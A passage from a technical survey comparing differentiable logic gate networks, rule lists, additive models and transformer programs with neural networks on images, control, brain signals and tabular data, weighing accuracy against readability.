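If outputs above 0.5 count as 1, the weighted average is right in all four rows. Using only the most probable gate gives the wrong output in the second row, so accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, a discretisation gap of 25 percentage points.

More training would help this unit. The slope of the output with respect to a gate's score is the gate's probability times the difference between its own output and the average. In the second row, this is 0.4 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.24 for the gate that passes a on, and 0.3 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.12 for each of the other two. With squared error and a step size of 1, one step brings all three probabilities to about a third. Training on the third row then raises a and OR relative to b. Only OR gains from both rows, so the unit eventually settles on OR. In practice, Petersen and colleagues found that most units settled on one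 gate, and the gap on MNIST was below 0.1 percentage points.

A network can have a large discretization gap even when every gate is nearly certain. Thore Gerlach proves this in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* with an artificial example. The network has 1,600 gates, its output is 0.04 times the number of gates that output 1, and the best possible output is 0.64. Each gate puts a probability of 99% on "always 0" and 1% on "always 1", so the relaxed gates add up to 16 and the output is 0.64. Keeping the most probable choice for every gate gives 0 instead, which raises the expected squared error by 0.64² ≈ 0.41. Setting any 16 gates to "always 1" and the rest to "always 0" would have kept the output at 0.64. With more gates, each can be even more certain while the loss stays the same. Considering gates one by one therefore cannot guarantee a good circuit.

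### Deeper networks and convolution

The original networks worked well only up to six layers. If all 16 gates have equal probability, a unit outputs exactly 0.5 whatever its inputs, because every gate has an opposite among the 16 and the outputs of the two average to 0.5. Random starting scores are not much better. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) reports that the gradient shrank to 10–20% of its size at each gate. After ten layers, at most about a ten-millionth is left, so the early gates hardly learn. Training was also slow, taking 90 hours on one graphics processor for a network of 5 million gates.

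Their remedy, which they call residual initialisation, starts each unit with a probability of about 90% assigned to passing its first input through. Signals and gradients then travel through many layers almost unchanged, and training replaces a pass-through with another operation where that helps.

They also replaced part of the random wiring with convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image. The detector is a small tree of learned gates instead of the usual weighted sum of neighbouring pixels. A tree of depth 2, for instance, takes four bits from one patch of the image, combines them in pairs with two gates, and combines the results with a third. After each stage, an OR over every 2 × 2 block of outputs records whether the pattern occurred anywhere in the block.

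On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, the older randomly wired networks reached about 62% accuracy. The largest convolutional version, which has 23 layers of logic, 15 of them trainable, reached 86.29% with 61 million gates. The best earlier designs for cheap hardware needed at least 29 times as many gates for similar accuracy.

### Closing the discretisation gap

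Deeper networks have larger gaps, because an error at one gate becomes a wrong input for the gates after it. Yousefi and colleagues reduced the gap by making training resemble the finished circuit. At every training step, each unit adds random numbers from the bell-like Gumbel distribution to its 16 scores and uses only the gate with the highest total. Because a hard choice has no slope, the backward pass uses a straight-through gradient, computed as if the unit had output a smooth mixture of gates.

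The experiments used CIFAR-10 and networks of 12 layers with 256,000 gates per layer. Discretisation could lower the ordinary networks' accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and the new method cut this gap by 98%. It also reached their best accuracy 4.5 times faster. In the ordinary networks, 49.81% of gates were unused, meaning their 16 probabilities were still about as spread out as before training. The new method left no gates unused. But final accuracy stayed below 58%.

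Researchers disagree about why the method works. Yousefi and colleagues argue that the noise steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the scores barely affect the error, so discretising does little damage. In *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, Kim (2026) separates the effects of the noise and the hard choice by training networks with each combination of the two. The table shows the largest gap during training, in percentage points, for six-layer networks on black-and-white MNIST digits.

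| What a unit outputs during training | Without noise | With Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of all gates | 24 | 40 |
| One gate | 0 | 1.1 |

Kim concludes that the hard choice of a single gate closes the gap and that noise alone makes it worse. A unit that uses a weighted average can lower the training error by blending several gates even if none of them is good by itself, and the weakness appears only when a single gate replaces the blend. However, Kim's comparison uses peak gaps at the setting that spreads the probabilities most evenly, and by the end of training the gaps for averaging had shrunk to 0.6 and 2.1. Yousefi and colleagues, by contrast, had found that noise alone reduced the gap in their deeper networks on CIFAR-10. The effect of noise may therefore depend on the task or the depth, but both studies found the smallest gaps when units used one gate at a time.

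Kim also found that combining noise with a hard choice can fail badly. The method has a temperature, a number that divides the scores when the backward pass computes gradients. At low temperatures, nearly all of the gradient goes to whichever gate the noise picked, so early random choices get reinforced. Accuracy fell from about 98% to 51% on the black-and-white digits, and to 18.9% on CIFAR-10. Starting with a high temperature and lowering it as the choice of gates became more certain prevented the collapse and kept CIFAR-10 accuracy at about 58%. Without noise or this schedule, hard selection scored as low as 50.9% on CIFAR-10 even though its gap was exactly zero, because the gap measures only how much worse the finished circuit is than the trained network.

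Rüttgers and colleagues blame the 16 scores. Their units learn the four output entries of a truth table directly, instead of a probability for each gate. Each entry is a number between 0 and 1 during training and is rounded to 0 or 1 at the end. The unit in the earlier example would store 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, which rounds to OR. This change removes the redundancy between a gate and its opposite, cuts parameter memory to a quarter, and reduced the number of training steps by a factor of 8.5 in one test. When they made the convolutional network five times deeper, their version was more than 1.3 times as accurate as the original on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. Most of that advantage came from a smaller discretisation gap. Their parameters are also easier to understand during training, because each is a truth-table entry that has not yet been rounded.

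The change also makes larger gates practical. A six-input gate has 64 truth-table entries, but there are 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possible six-input gates, too many to give each its own score. In tests, six-input gates cut the number of training steps by a further factor of 8.4.

Gerlach compares six ways of discretising convolutional gate networks on CIFAR-10. On one small network, the standard method, which discretises after training, reached 64.6% accuracy. Fixing all the gates two thirds of the way through, then training whatever was still adjustable, gave 66.4%. A more elaborate method, which fixes each gate only when the gradient indicates that this will reduce the error, gave 66.3%. On a larger network of another design, all six methods scored between 70.5% and 71.4%. Carefully timing when each gate is fixed seems to add little once part of the training uses fixed gates.

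### Image scores beside those of continuous networks

The remedies for the discretisation gap raise accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a few percentage points, but ordinary neural networks are ahead by much more than that. Residual networks, a standard convolutional design, reached about 93.6% in 2015. A large vision transformer, first trained on hundreds of millions of other images, reached 99.5% in 2020.

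| Model | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Gate network with noise and hard choices, Yousefi and colleagues | about 58% |
| Gate network with four parameters per gate, Rüttgers and colleagues | 57.5% |
| Two-layer convolutional neural network, Rüttgers and colleagues | 64.0% |
| Convolutional gate network, Petersen and colleagues (2024) | 86.3% |
| Residual network, 2015 | 93.6% |
| Vision transformer, 2020 | 99.5% |

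The two-layer neural network is the closest to a like-for-like comparison, because Rüttgers and colleagues gave it the same low-resolution inputs as their gate network. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-100, it scored 39.2% against the gate network's 29.5%. The gate network did better on easier greyscale images, with 94.0% against 92.9% on MNIST and 82.3% against 77.7% on pictures of clothing. On ImageNet32, a shrunken version of a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, both models scored only about 5%. A wide residual network had reached about 59% on ImageNet32 in 2017, so the near-tie does not show that gates can keep up on hard images.

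The problem on CIFAR-10 seems to be generalising to unseen images. Rüttgers and colleagues report that even the shallow gate networks from earlier work fit the training images perfectly after a short time. In the inequality for excess error, statistical error therefore matters more here than approximation or optimisation error. Enlarging the training set with cropped and mirrored copies, switching gates off at random during training, and adding residual connections all failed to solve the problem.

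They suspect the random wiring and the coarse inputs. In their tests, higher resolution helped convolutional neural networks but not gate networks. Several newer designs change the wiring or the inputs. *LILogic Net* (2025) learns each gate's inputs, choosing either from all available signals or from a shortlist of 32. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) connects every gate to the original input as well as to the previous layer. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (2026) compares each colour channel with 31 thresholds to keep more of the colour information, and replaces the fixed gate trees in the last convolutional stage with dynamic ones.

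Researchers usually test gate networks on images, but some have also used them for sequences. *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025), for example, applies them to translation.

### Learning from a neural teacher

Neural networks are easier to train, so one approach, called distillation, is to train a neural network first and then train the logic network to imitate it. For a smudged letter labeled "O", the neural network might give 70% to O and 25% to Q, which gives the logic network information about how similar the two look. Hee Yun Suh and Niraj Jha tried this in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, using 20 datasets whose inputs are tables of measurements or categories. Their logic networks learn the gates, the signals each gate receives, and the thresholds that turn numbers into bits. Training alternates between choosing gates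 and choosing connections, and the error combines penalties for differing from the neural network's output and for getting the label wrong.

The experiments compared four versions of the method. Two used the teacher throughout but tuned its influence differently, one used it only while choosing gates, and one used it only while choosing connections. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each class so that a rare disease counts as much as its absence.

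| Dataset | Neural teacher | Logic network alone | Best distilled version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 79.3 | 59.4 | 74.9 |
| Heart | 83.8 | 79.7 | 86.6 |
| Letter | 97.0 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| PDAC | 83.7 | 56.4 | 56.8 |
| Stroke | 94.9 | 77.3 | 75.4 |
| Average of all 20 | 85.5 | 76.9 | 79.9 |

Distillation recovered most of the loss on the liver data, and the student did better than its teacher on the heart data. Distillation barely helped on PDAC, and on the stroke data all four versions did worse than the logic network alone. The student stayed more than 20 points behind its teacher on the letter data.

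The column for the best version is also too favourable, because it shows whichever of the four did best on the test data. Each version averages between 76.4% and 77.9% across the 20 datasets, compared with 76.9% without a teacher. The average gain is at most one point, while the gap to the neural networks is more than eight. A better training signal does not seem to be enough to close that gap.

Distillation can still save time. On a larger dataset about people's incomes, searching for good settings and training a logic network in the usual way took 13 hours, and the network scored 82.64%. Training one with a teacher model and no search took 3 hours, and it scored 82.60%. The teacher trained in about 5 minutes and scored 85.50%.

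### Control and brain signals

Logic networks come much closer to matching neural networks when they control simulated robots. Kresse and Lampert (2026), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, train controllers made of lookup tables with six input bits and one output bit each. Each sensor reading becomes 63 bits, one for each threshold it is compared against. The bits pass through two layers of about 1,024 tables, and the number of 1s in each group of output bits determines how strongly a joint pushes. The controllers learn by trial and error with a standard algorithm. The networks that estimate future rewards during training remain continuous, because only the controller has to be discrete.

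The table gives the median total reward of ten trained controllers on each of five simulated bodies.

| Task | Ordinary neural network | Lookup tables |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,600 | 5,700 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,500 | 7,500 |
| Hopper | 2,800 | 3,100 |
| Humanoid | 6,200 | 6,100 |
| Walker2d | 5,000 | 5,000 |

On four tasks, the differences between table controllers and neural networks are small compared with the variation between training runs. The HalfCheetah table controller learned to run, but more slowly. Its reward rose steadily with the number of tables, and a version with 16,384 tables per layer and finer sensor readings earned a reward above 10,300. The loss on this task seems to come mostly from limited size, and adding tables recovers most of it. When Kresse and Lampert added noise to the sensor readings, the table controllers generally held up as well as neural networks or better,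 except that the smallest ones did worse on Humanoid.

*Differentiable Logic Gate Networks for Low-Latency EEG Classification on Edge Devices* (Dharia, Smith and Valderrama, 2026) compares logic gate networks with neural networks on four datasets of electrical brain recordings. The models are matched at four sizes, from 50,000 to 500,000 parameters. In screening for dementia, the gate network reached a macro F1 score (an average over classes that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of 80.2%, which was 6.8% higher than the neural network's. The neural network did moderately better at recognising three emotions. Matching by size makes the comparison fair for small wearable devices, but it does not show how the gate network would compare with the best neural network of any size.

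These results suggest that the loss in fitting power depends heavily on the task. A few dozen joint angles and speeds can be enough to control a simulated walker, and each is meaningful by itself. With a photograph, the network has to build useful features out of thousands of pixels that individually mean very little.

### Speed, hardware and readability

Most of this research aims to make computation fast and efficient, and the gains there are large. The first gate networks classified more than a million MNIST images per second on a single processor core. Kresse and Lampert's standard controllers choose an action in 20 to 30 billionths of a second on a small programmable chip, using about 2 billionths of a joule. Neural controllers with weights of only 2 or 3 bits use about 30 to 40,000 times as much energy on the same chip. In the emotion task of Dharia and colleagues, the neural network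 took 2.3 times as long as the gate network and needed 14 times as much storage.

A fast circuit can still be unreadable. At one gate per second, a person would need almost two years to check the 61 million gates of the largest convolutional network, although many are copies of the same detector at different positions. The programmable chip has built-in lookup tables with six inputs, so using all six takes no extra hardware. Kresse and Lampert therefore suggest choosing the number of inputs to suit the hardware, but a reader has to check 64 rows in a six-input table instead of the four in a two-input table.

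Each table in Kresse and Lampert's controllers connects to only six bits, so a reader can list the sensor readings and thresholds that a controller uses. The Humanoid controllers used an average of 275 of the 376 readings. The torso's velocity had the most connections, which makes sense because the reward depends strongly on moving forward. A reader can easily verify that the unconnected readings cannot affect the controller's behaviour. The number of connections is a weaker guide to a reading's importance, since Kresse and Lampert suspect that many connections contribute little. The list also doesn't explain how the controller walks, because that depends on more than 130,000 table entries as well.

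Suh and Jha's networks are much smaller, and software simplifies their logic further after training. Suh and Jha trace how one network, which detects hepatitis C using four of the 12 available features, classified one patient. Eight votes favoured disease and seven favoured health. The votes for disease came from three blood values: alkaline phosphatase above 40.62 units per litre, aspartate aminotransferase of at most 55.09, and gamma-glutamyl transferase of at most 36.22. The patient did have the disease, but most healthy adults also meet all three conditions. A doctor who read this explanation would therefore have good reason to question the rule, even though the network's balanced accuracy is 93.6%.

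People can read only small circuits this way, such as this one or the cellular automata that other researchers have trained with logic gates. Larger circuits may still be easier than neural networks for software to check, because they already have the Boolean form that many proof tools use. Training takes a lot of memory, since relaxation stores at least four real numbers for every two-input gate. Kresse and Lampert say that, for now, this makes it feasible to train their controllers only in simulation, not on the device that will run them.

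## Accuracy comparisons on tabular data

The strongest claim that readable models need not be less accurate concerns tabular data, where each row is a person or thing and each column is a meaningful measurement, such as age or blood pressure. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Rudin argues that logistic regression and rule lists often do about as well on such data as deep neural networks or boosted trees (models that add up hundreds of small decision trees), provided that the analyst prepares the data well. The claim does not cover images and sound, where the raw inputs are pixels and audio samples. One accurate, readable model is enough to refute a *necessary* trade-off, but finding out how often readability lowers accuracy, and by how much, requires comparisons on many datasets.

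### The three-rule list and COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example is the three-rule CORELS list for predicting rearrest in Broward County. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares CORELS lists with COMPAS, which scores people from 1 to 10, by treating a score of 5 or more as a prediction of rearrest. Across ten splits of the data, average accuracy was 66.5% for the lists and 66.0% for COMPAS. Accuracy varied by almost 2 percentage points between splits, so the two methods are effectively tied. Both also had much higher false positive rates for Black people than for white people. The rule list uses only age, sex and prior offences, so a reader can see that its difference in error rates must come from those factors.

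Rudin adds that COMPAS is prone to data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of its more than 130 answers, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake.

The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence about complexity than it looks, because COMPAS is secret rather than complicated. According to Rudin, experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that it would be readable if the company published it. The rule lists were also trained on Broward County's own records, while COMPAS is a general-purpose tool.

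A better test compares rules with a strong neural network on the same records, as *TT-Sparse* does. On 4,966 rearrest records, its rule model scored an AUC of 0.730 with only nine conditions, and the neural network TabM scored 0.731. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) For rearrest, then, Rudin's conclusion still holds when rules are compared with a much stronger model than COMPAS.

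### How TT-Sparse learns its rules

TT-Sparse trains by gradient descent but ends with written rules. It first cuts each numerical column at four to six thresholds, so that age might become "over 30", "over 42" and so on. Each unit then selects a few of these yes-or-no inputs, usually between two and six. Every input has a learned score, and the unit uses only the k inputs with the highest scores. A hard selection has no slope, so the backward pass replaces it with a smooth formula that gives input i a selection probability of

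πᵢ = σ(sᵢ/τ + c)

Here sᵢ is the input's score, σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ controls how closely the formula resembles a hard selection. The number c makes the probabilities add up to k. Inputs that narrowly missed selection still receive a gradient, so they can replace selected ones later in training.

During training, each unit is a small threshold neuron that takes only its chosen inputs. Six yes-or-no inputs have only 64 combinations, so software can run the trained unit on all of them and record its truth table. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard tool from circuit design, then shortens the table into an OR of ANDs by merging rows that differ only in an input that doesn't affect the output.

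When a row never occurs in the training data, the algorithm gives it whichever output makes the formula shorter. For units with six inputs, this cuts the average formula from 19.2 conditions to 7.1. But the shorter formula may not match the trained unit's output on those rows.

The finished model multiplies each rule and raw input by a real-valued weight, adds the results, and turns the total into a probability. One model for heart disease starts at −1.04, adds 0.97 if the patient has chest pain during exercise, and adds 1.13 if part of the heart trace is flat. If none of the model's other terms applies, a patient with both signs has a total of 1.06, or a 74% probability of heart disease, and a patient with neither has a 26% probability.

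Such a model is only partly discrete. In the paper's example, which classifies three species of iris, the truth tables supply one rule with two conditions, and the rest of the model is a weighted sum of four measurements. Accuracy falls if the raw inputs do not feed directly into the sum.

The tables are also limited because each one comes from a threshold neuron, which cannot express XOR and can produce only 40.6% of the possible three-input tables. Removing this limit made the model worse on 24 of 27 datasets, so on data like these the extra expressiveness seems to hurt through overfitting more than it helps.

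### Where rules lose to a neural network

*TT-Sparse* covers 28 datasets, 14 of which have a yes-or-no target. The table lists those 14 by size. "Conditions" counts every condition in the rule model, including repeats, and the last column shows how far ahead TabM was.

| Dataset | Rows | TT-Sparse AUC | Conditions | TabM AUC | TabM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation | 748 | 0.755 | 15 | 0.719 | −0.036 |
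| Diabetes | 768 | 0.821 | 14 | 0.796 | −0.025 |
| Heart disease | 918 | 0.931 | 11 | 0.924 | −0.007 |
| Credit risk | 1,000 | 0.792 | 54 | 0.733 | −0.059 |
| Rearrest | 4,966 | 0.730 | 9 | 0.731 | 0.001 |
| Eye movements | 7,608 | 0.631 | 76 | 0.680 | 0.049 |
| Credit card default | 13,272 | 0.792 | 128 | 0.788 | −0.004 |
| California housing | 20,640 | 0.931 | 62 | 0.967 | 0.036 |
| Electricity | 38,474 | 0.882 | 99 | 0.967 | 0.085 |
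| Jungle chess | 44,819 | 0.892 | 262 | 0.997 | 0.105 |
| Bank marketing | 45,210 | 0.910 | 112 | 0.935 | 0.025 |
| Income | 48,842 | 0.915 | 152 | 0.923 | 0.008 |
| Road safety | 111,762 | 0.776 | 236 | 0.885 | 0.109 |
| Forest cover | 423,680 | 0.855 | 194 | 0.980 | 0.125 |

TabM was ahead on nine of the 14 datasets. Its median lead was 0.017, and its largest was 0.125. The rules scored higher on all four datasets with 1,000 rows or fewer and lower on all seven with more than 20,000. The rank correlation between the number of rows and TabM's lead is 0.83, where 1 would mean that the datasets rank in the same order on both measures. The rules' wins on small datasets could be luck, because none is much bigger than its margin of error. Their losses on the largest datasets are many times bigger than the margins of error.

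Dataset size does not fully explain TabM's lead, which is 0.105 on jungle chess but at most 0.025 on the similarly large bank marketing and income datasets. In a board game, the position of the pieces determines who can win, whereas whether someone earns a high salary or accepts a bank's offer depends on many things that the table leaves out. This fits Semenova and colleagues' argument that simple models do relatively well when outcomes are noisy.

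The rules lost more accuracy when the task was to predict a number. TabM explained more of the variation in the outcome than TT-Sparse on all seven regression datasets, by a median of about 7 percentage points. The largest gap was on crime rates, where TabM explained 65% of the variation and TT-Sparse 36%. But RuleFit, an older method that combines rules with a linear model, also explained 65% with 79 conditions, so that gap is due to a weakness of TT-Sparse rather than of rules in general.

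The number of classes mattered little. On seven datasets with three to nine classes, TT-Sparse was behind TabM on three, by at most 0.012. But none of these datasets has more than 6,500 rows, and the distilled logic networks of Suh and Jha fell far behind their neural teacher at recognising 26 letters. Across all 28 datasets, TabM was ahead on 19 and TT-Sparse on eight, and they tied on one.

### Accuracy against length

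*TT-Sparse* cites a study with human readers to argue that people cannot understand rule sets with more than about 50 conditions. Only eight of its 28 models are below that limit. The models for jungle chess and road safety have more than 200 conditions each and are still far less accurate than TabM.

Many of TT-Sparse's conditions add very little accuracy. The Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), an earlier method that also trains rules by gradient descent, reached 0.878 on jungle chess with 28 conditions, compared with 0.892 for TT-Sparse with 262. On forest cover, RuleFit reached 0.847 with 39 conditions, and TT-Sparse reached 0.855 with 194. RRL can also produce long models, such as the one for forest cover, which used 325 conditions and still scored 0.128 below TabM.

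On the road safety dataset, a longer rule list did improve accuracy. Classy, a rule-list method, reached 0.844 with 1,348 conditions, closing more than half of the accuracy gap between TT-Sparse and TabM, but few people would read a list that long.

Decision trees that minimise error plus a penalty for size are among the smallest models on the curve. GOSDT, which finds a provably optimal tree of this kind, used only five conditions on bank marketing but scored an AUC of 0.666, against 0.935 for TabM. Part of this gap arises because a small tree sorts customers into a few groups and cannot rank those within a group, which lowers its AUC even if most of its yes-or-no answers are right.

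Better search does not seem to close the gap. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared optimal trees built by GOSDT with greedy trees on 79 binary classification datasets. The optimal trees were much smaller but slightly less accurate, and they took about 100 times as long to train. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, remove most of that delay by searching thoroughly near the top of the tree and growing the lower branches greedily. They report negligible loss in performance compared with optimal trees. Careful search therefore mainly makes trees smaller. Small trees probably lack accuracy because they are limited in what they can express, rather than because the search misses the best one.

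Single trees also did worse than boosted trees on all seven datasets where *XNNTab* (2025) compares them. XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, had the higher macro F1 score by a median of 0.042 and a maximum of 0.190.

### Readable models with continuous parameters

Additive models, like rules, are a readable option for tables. They add up one curve per column, so if the curve for age is at 0.4 for a 60-year-old, age adds 0.4 to that person's score whatever the other columns contain. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a popular version that also includes terms for a few pairs of columns. It stores each curve as a lookup table with a real number for each narrow range of values, so its parameters are continuous but a person can still say what each one does.

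Additive models without pairwise interaction terms cannot represent XOR, which a truth table can represent in four rows. Additive models also produce a graded score, whereas a rule list produces a decision that someone can work out from memory. But they can follow a gradual change in risk without a long chain of thresholds.

Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, and the EBM was clearly ahead on the 137 regression datasets. Decision trees and plain linear models were in the lowest group. Trees fell further behind when the test cases came from a part of the outcome range missing from the training data. Each leaf outputs the average outcome of its training examples, so a tree cannot predict a value higher than any in its training data.

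On the 79 binary classification datasets, the EBM's advantage was small, and trees, logistic regression and most other methods were hard to tell apart. Billa and colleagues tried to use traits such as the number of rows, the number of columns and the balance between classes to predict which method would do best. This worked for regression but rarely for classification. The study included no boosted trees or ordinary neural networks, so it cannot show the full loss of accuracy from choosing a readable model.

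Additive models provide some of the best evidence for Rudin's side. The organisers of FICO's 2018 credit-scoring competition asked for black boxes with explanations attached, but an additive model won a prize, and Rudin reports that readable models were as accurate as the others. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and concluded that there is no strict trade-off. These results support readable models but provide little evidence for discrete rules.

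### Boosted trees and foundation models

The *TabArena* (2025) benchmark tests readable and unreadable models under one protocol. It now has 51 datasets, and *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a leaderboard with 99 entries. Tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge numbers of other tables, often synthetic ones, rank highest. Such a network takes the labelled rows of a new table as part of its input and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. Even someone who understood them all would not find the rule for a particular hospital's patients in the weights, because the network computes that rule from the hospital's data when it makes predictions.

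The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A lead of 400 points means one model should beat another on about ten datasets for every one it loses. The last column shows how much lower, on average, the error of the best model on each dataset was than that of the listed model.

| Model | Elo | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
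| RealMLP (neural network), tuned | 1,476 | 15.1% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees), tuned | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| XGBoost, default settings | 1,209 | 20.8% |
| EBM, default settings | 1,192 | 22.2% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 28.0% |
| Linear model, tuned | 988 | 33.8% |

The tuned entries also combine several versions of the same model. Based on these ratings, CatBoost should beat the EBM on about 70% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM on about 98%. The EBM and CatBoost differ only modestly in error, but the foundation models are much further ahead. In the original 2025 leaderboard, the best neural network led LightGBM, another boosting program, by only 37 points. Kumo-Tabular now leads LightGBM by 547. The best unreadable models for tables were much weaker when Rudin wrote in 2018.

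The leaderboard has no rule lists or single decision trees, so it doesn't directly measure how much accuracy discrete rules lose. EBMs were more accurate than trees in the study by Billa and colleagues but less accurate than boosted trees on the leaderboard, so small trees would probably be even further behind boosted trees. This is only an inference, because the two benchmarks use different datasets.

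Cheng and colleagues also report results on BeyondArena, a larger benchmark with 142 datasets, where the only simple models are linear. Default XGBoost is rated 1,000. The best linear entry was rated 949 on classification but only 793 on regression, so simple models again trailed by more on regression.

### Disputes about fair comparison

Rudin blames part of the apparent trade-off on how researchers publish. Journals and conferences prefer large improvements, which encourages authors to tune their own method carefully, neglect competing methods, and leave out datasets where theirs does badly. Rudin also objects to comparing a tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018.

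Tuning can matter as much as the choice of model. On the TabArena leaderboard, tuning and ensembling raised XGBoost's score by 150 points, slightly more than the 146-point gap between the EBM and CatBoost. A researcher who compared a tuned EBM with XGBoost at its default settings would therefore find no loss of accuracy from using the readable model. But TabArena tunes both kinds of model under the same rules and the EBM is still behind, so a failure to tune readable models cannot explain the gap.

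The settings listed in *TT-Sparse* allow 45 combinations for its own method, but nine for GOSDT and only three for GLRM, two other rule learners. All three authors work for Implicant, which sells products built on the method. TT-Sparse's lead over other rule learners may therefore be overstated. Its losses to TabM may be overstated too, since TabM's settings allow 1,728 combinations.

The truth tables also lose information when numbers are converted into bits. With six thresholds per column, they treat everyone between two neighbouring thresholds alike, while TabM uses the exact values. Extra thresholds are unlikely to recover much accuracy, since in the paper's tests it stopped improving at about seven, and they would give readers more conditions to check.

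Rudin partly answers the complaint about long rule sets by noting that a long model can still give short explanations. If a bank refuses a loan whenever any one of several hundred ANDs is true, it can explain a refusal by showing the applicant just the one that applied. This works for an OR of ANDs, but not for TT-Sparse or RRL, which add up weighted rules. In those models, one rule can push the score up while five others push it down, so the explanation has to include all of them.

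Easy datasets make readable models look better than they are. TT-Sparse and TabM both scored 1.000 on a dataset of 178 wines, and the test set for irises has only 30 flowers. Such results cannot reveal a difference between methods, yet they count as much in an average as results on the forest cover dataset, which has 423,680 rows. An older result that people often quote in favour of simple models can also make them look better than they are. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a popular collection of datasets. Suppose that guessing the most common answer is wrong 40% of the time and the best model is wrong 10% of the time. A simple model that achieves 90% of this improvement is wrong 13% of the time, which is 30% more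 mistakes than the best model makes.

Rudin's most serious objection is that benchmarks fix the data in advance. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Reading the models exposed errors in the records and false assumptions about how the data had been produced, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse and readable. A critic could reply that clean data helps every model, so an analyst could use a readable model to find the errors and then train a black box on the corrected records. This takes extra work and the final model would still be unreadable, but the analyst would get the benefit of reading a model without relying on rules for the final predictions.

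Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black-box model should have to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Based on the results in *TT-Sparse*, a company selling an opaque rearrest score would have to justify it with an advantage of 0.001. A company selling an opaque road-safety model could report an advantage of 0.109 over TT-Sparse, or 0.041 over a rule list with 1,348 conditions.

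## Experiments on readable transformers and recurrent networks

Rudin's argument for readable models does not cover language. An age column means the same thing in every row of a table, but the word "right" can mean a direction, a legal claim or "correct", depending on the words around it. A model of text therefore has to combine words before it can infer much from them.

### Why attention is hard to write as a table

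Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. It then updates these lists layer by layer. In each layer, a feed-forward step processes every token separately, and an attention step moves information between tokens. For attention, the network multiplies each token's list by learned weights to get a query, a key and a value. It then multiplies one token's query by another token's key. The higher the product, the more of the second token's value it adds to the first token's list. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights.

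An 8-bit signal has 256 possible values, so a table of its products with a fixed weight, such as 0.93, needs only 256 rows. Attention multiplies two signals that both change with the text, so a table for a single product needs 65,536 rows. An attention head in DistilGPT2, a small language model, adds up 64 such products to compare two tokens. A full table of the results would have about 10³⁰⁸ rows.

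A circuit can carry out the multiplication instead. In *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a circuit of 240 AND terms that multiplies 8-bit numbers exactly. They used it for every multiplication between signals in BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, and BERT's predictions stayed the same on every tweet they tried. But such a circuit only expresses the arithmetic in bits, so a readable model needs a simpler kind of attention or far fewer weights.

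### Transformers trained as programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restrict each head to a small rule table and train the network under that restriction. Every token has named variables, each with a fixed number of possible values. The first two variables are the token itself and its position. A head reads one variable as the query, one as the key and one as the value. Its table maps each value of the query variable to a single matching key value. The head finds the nearest token with that key value and copies the token's value variable into a new variable that no later step can overwrite.

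One of their tasks shows how two such heads work together. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, as in a1b2b2a, and the correct output is the number that followed the same letter earlier, here 1. In the trained model, the first head's table matches each position with the one before it, so every token gets a copy of its predecessor. The second head's table matches each letter with itself, using these copies as keys. For the final "a", it finds the token whose predecessor was "a", which is the 1, and copies it. The model made no mistakes on new sequences.

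Other attention heads count matching tokens instead of copying one. Feed-forward steps also become lookup tables, and a table with two input variables of eight values each has 64 rows. Training uses the same kind of relaxation as logic gate networks, with Gumbel noise. Software then converts the trained model into a Python program with exactly the same outputs, which a programmer can step through in an ordinary debugger.

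Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, reran this method and compared it with an improved version. The table gives percent accuracy on seven small tasks, with inputs of at most 16 tokens for the bracket tasks and 8 for the others. Length is the number of active rules and operations in the program, not printed lines.

| Task | 2023 result | 2025 rerun | Adaptive version | Length, rerun | Length, adaptive |
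|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 99.8 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 859 | 779 |
| Count each letter | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 199 | 189 |
| Count letters that are equally common | 98.4 | 66.8 | 91.8 | 586 | 513 |
| Sort | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 945 | 895 |
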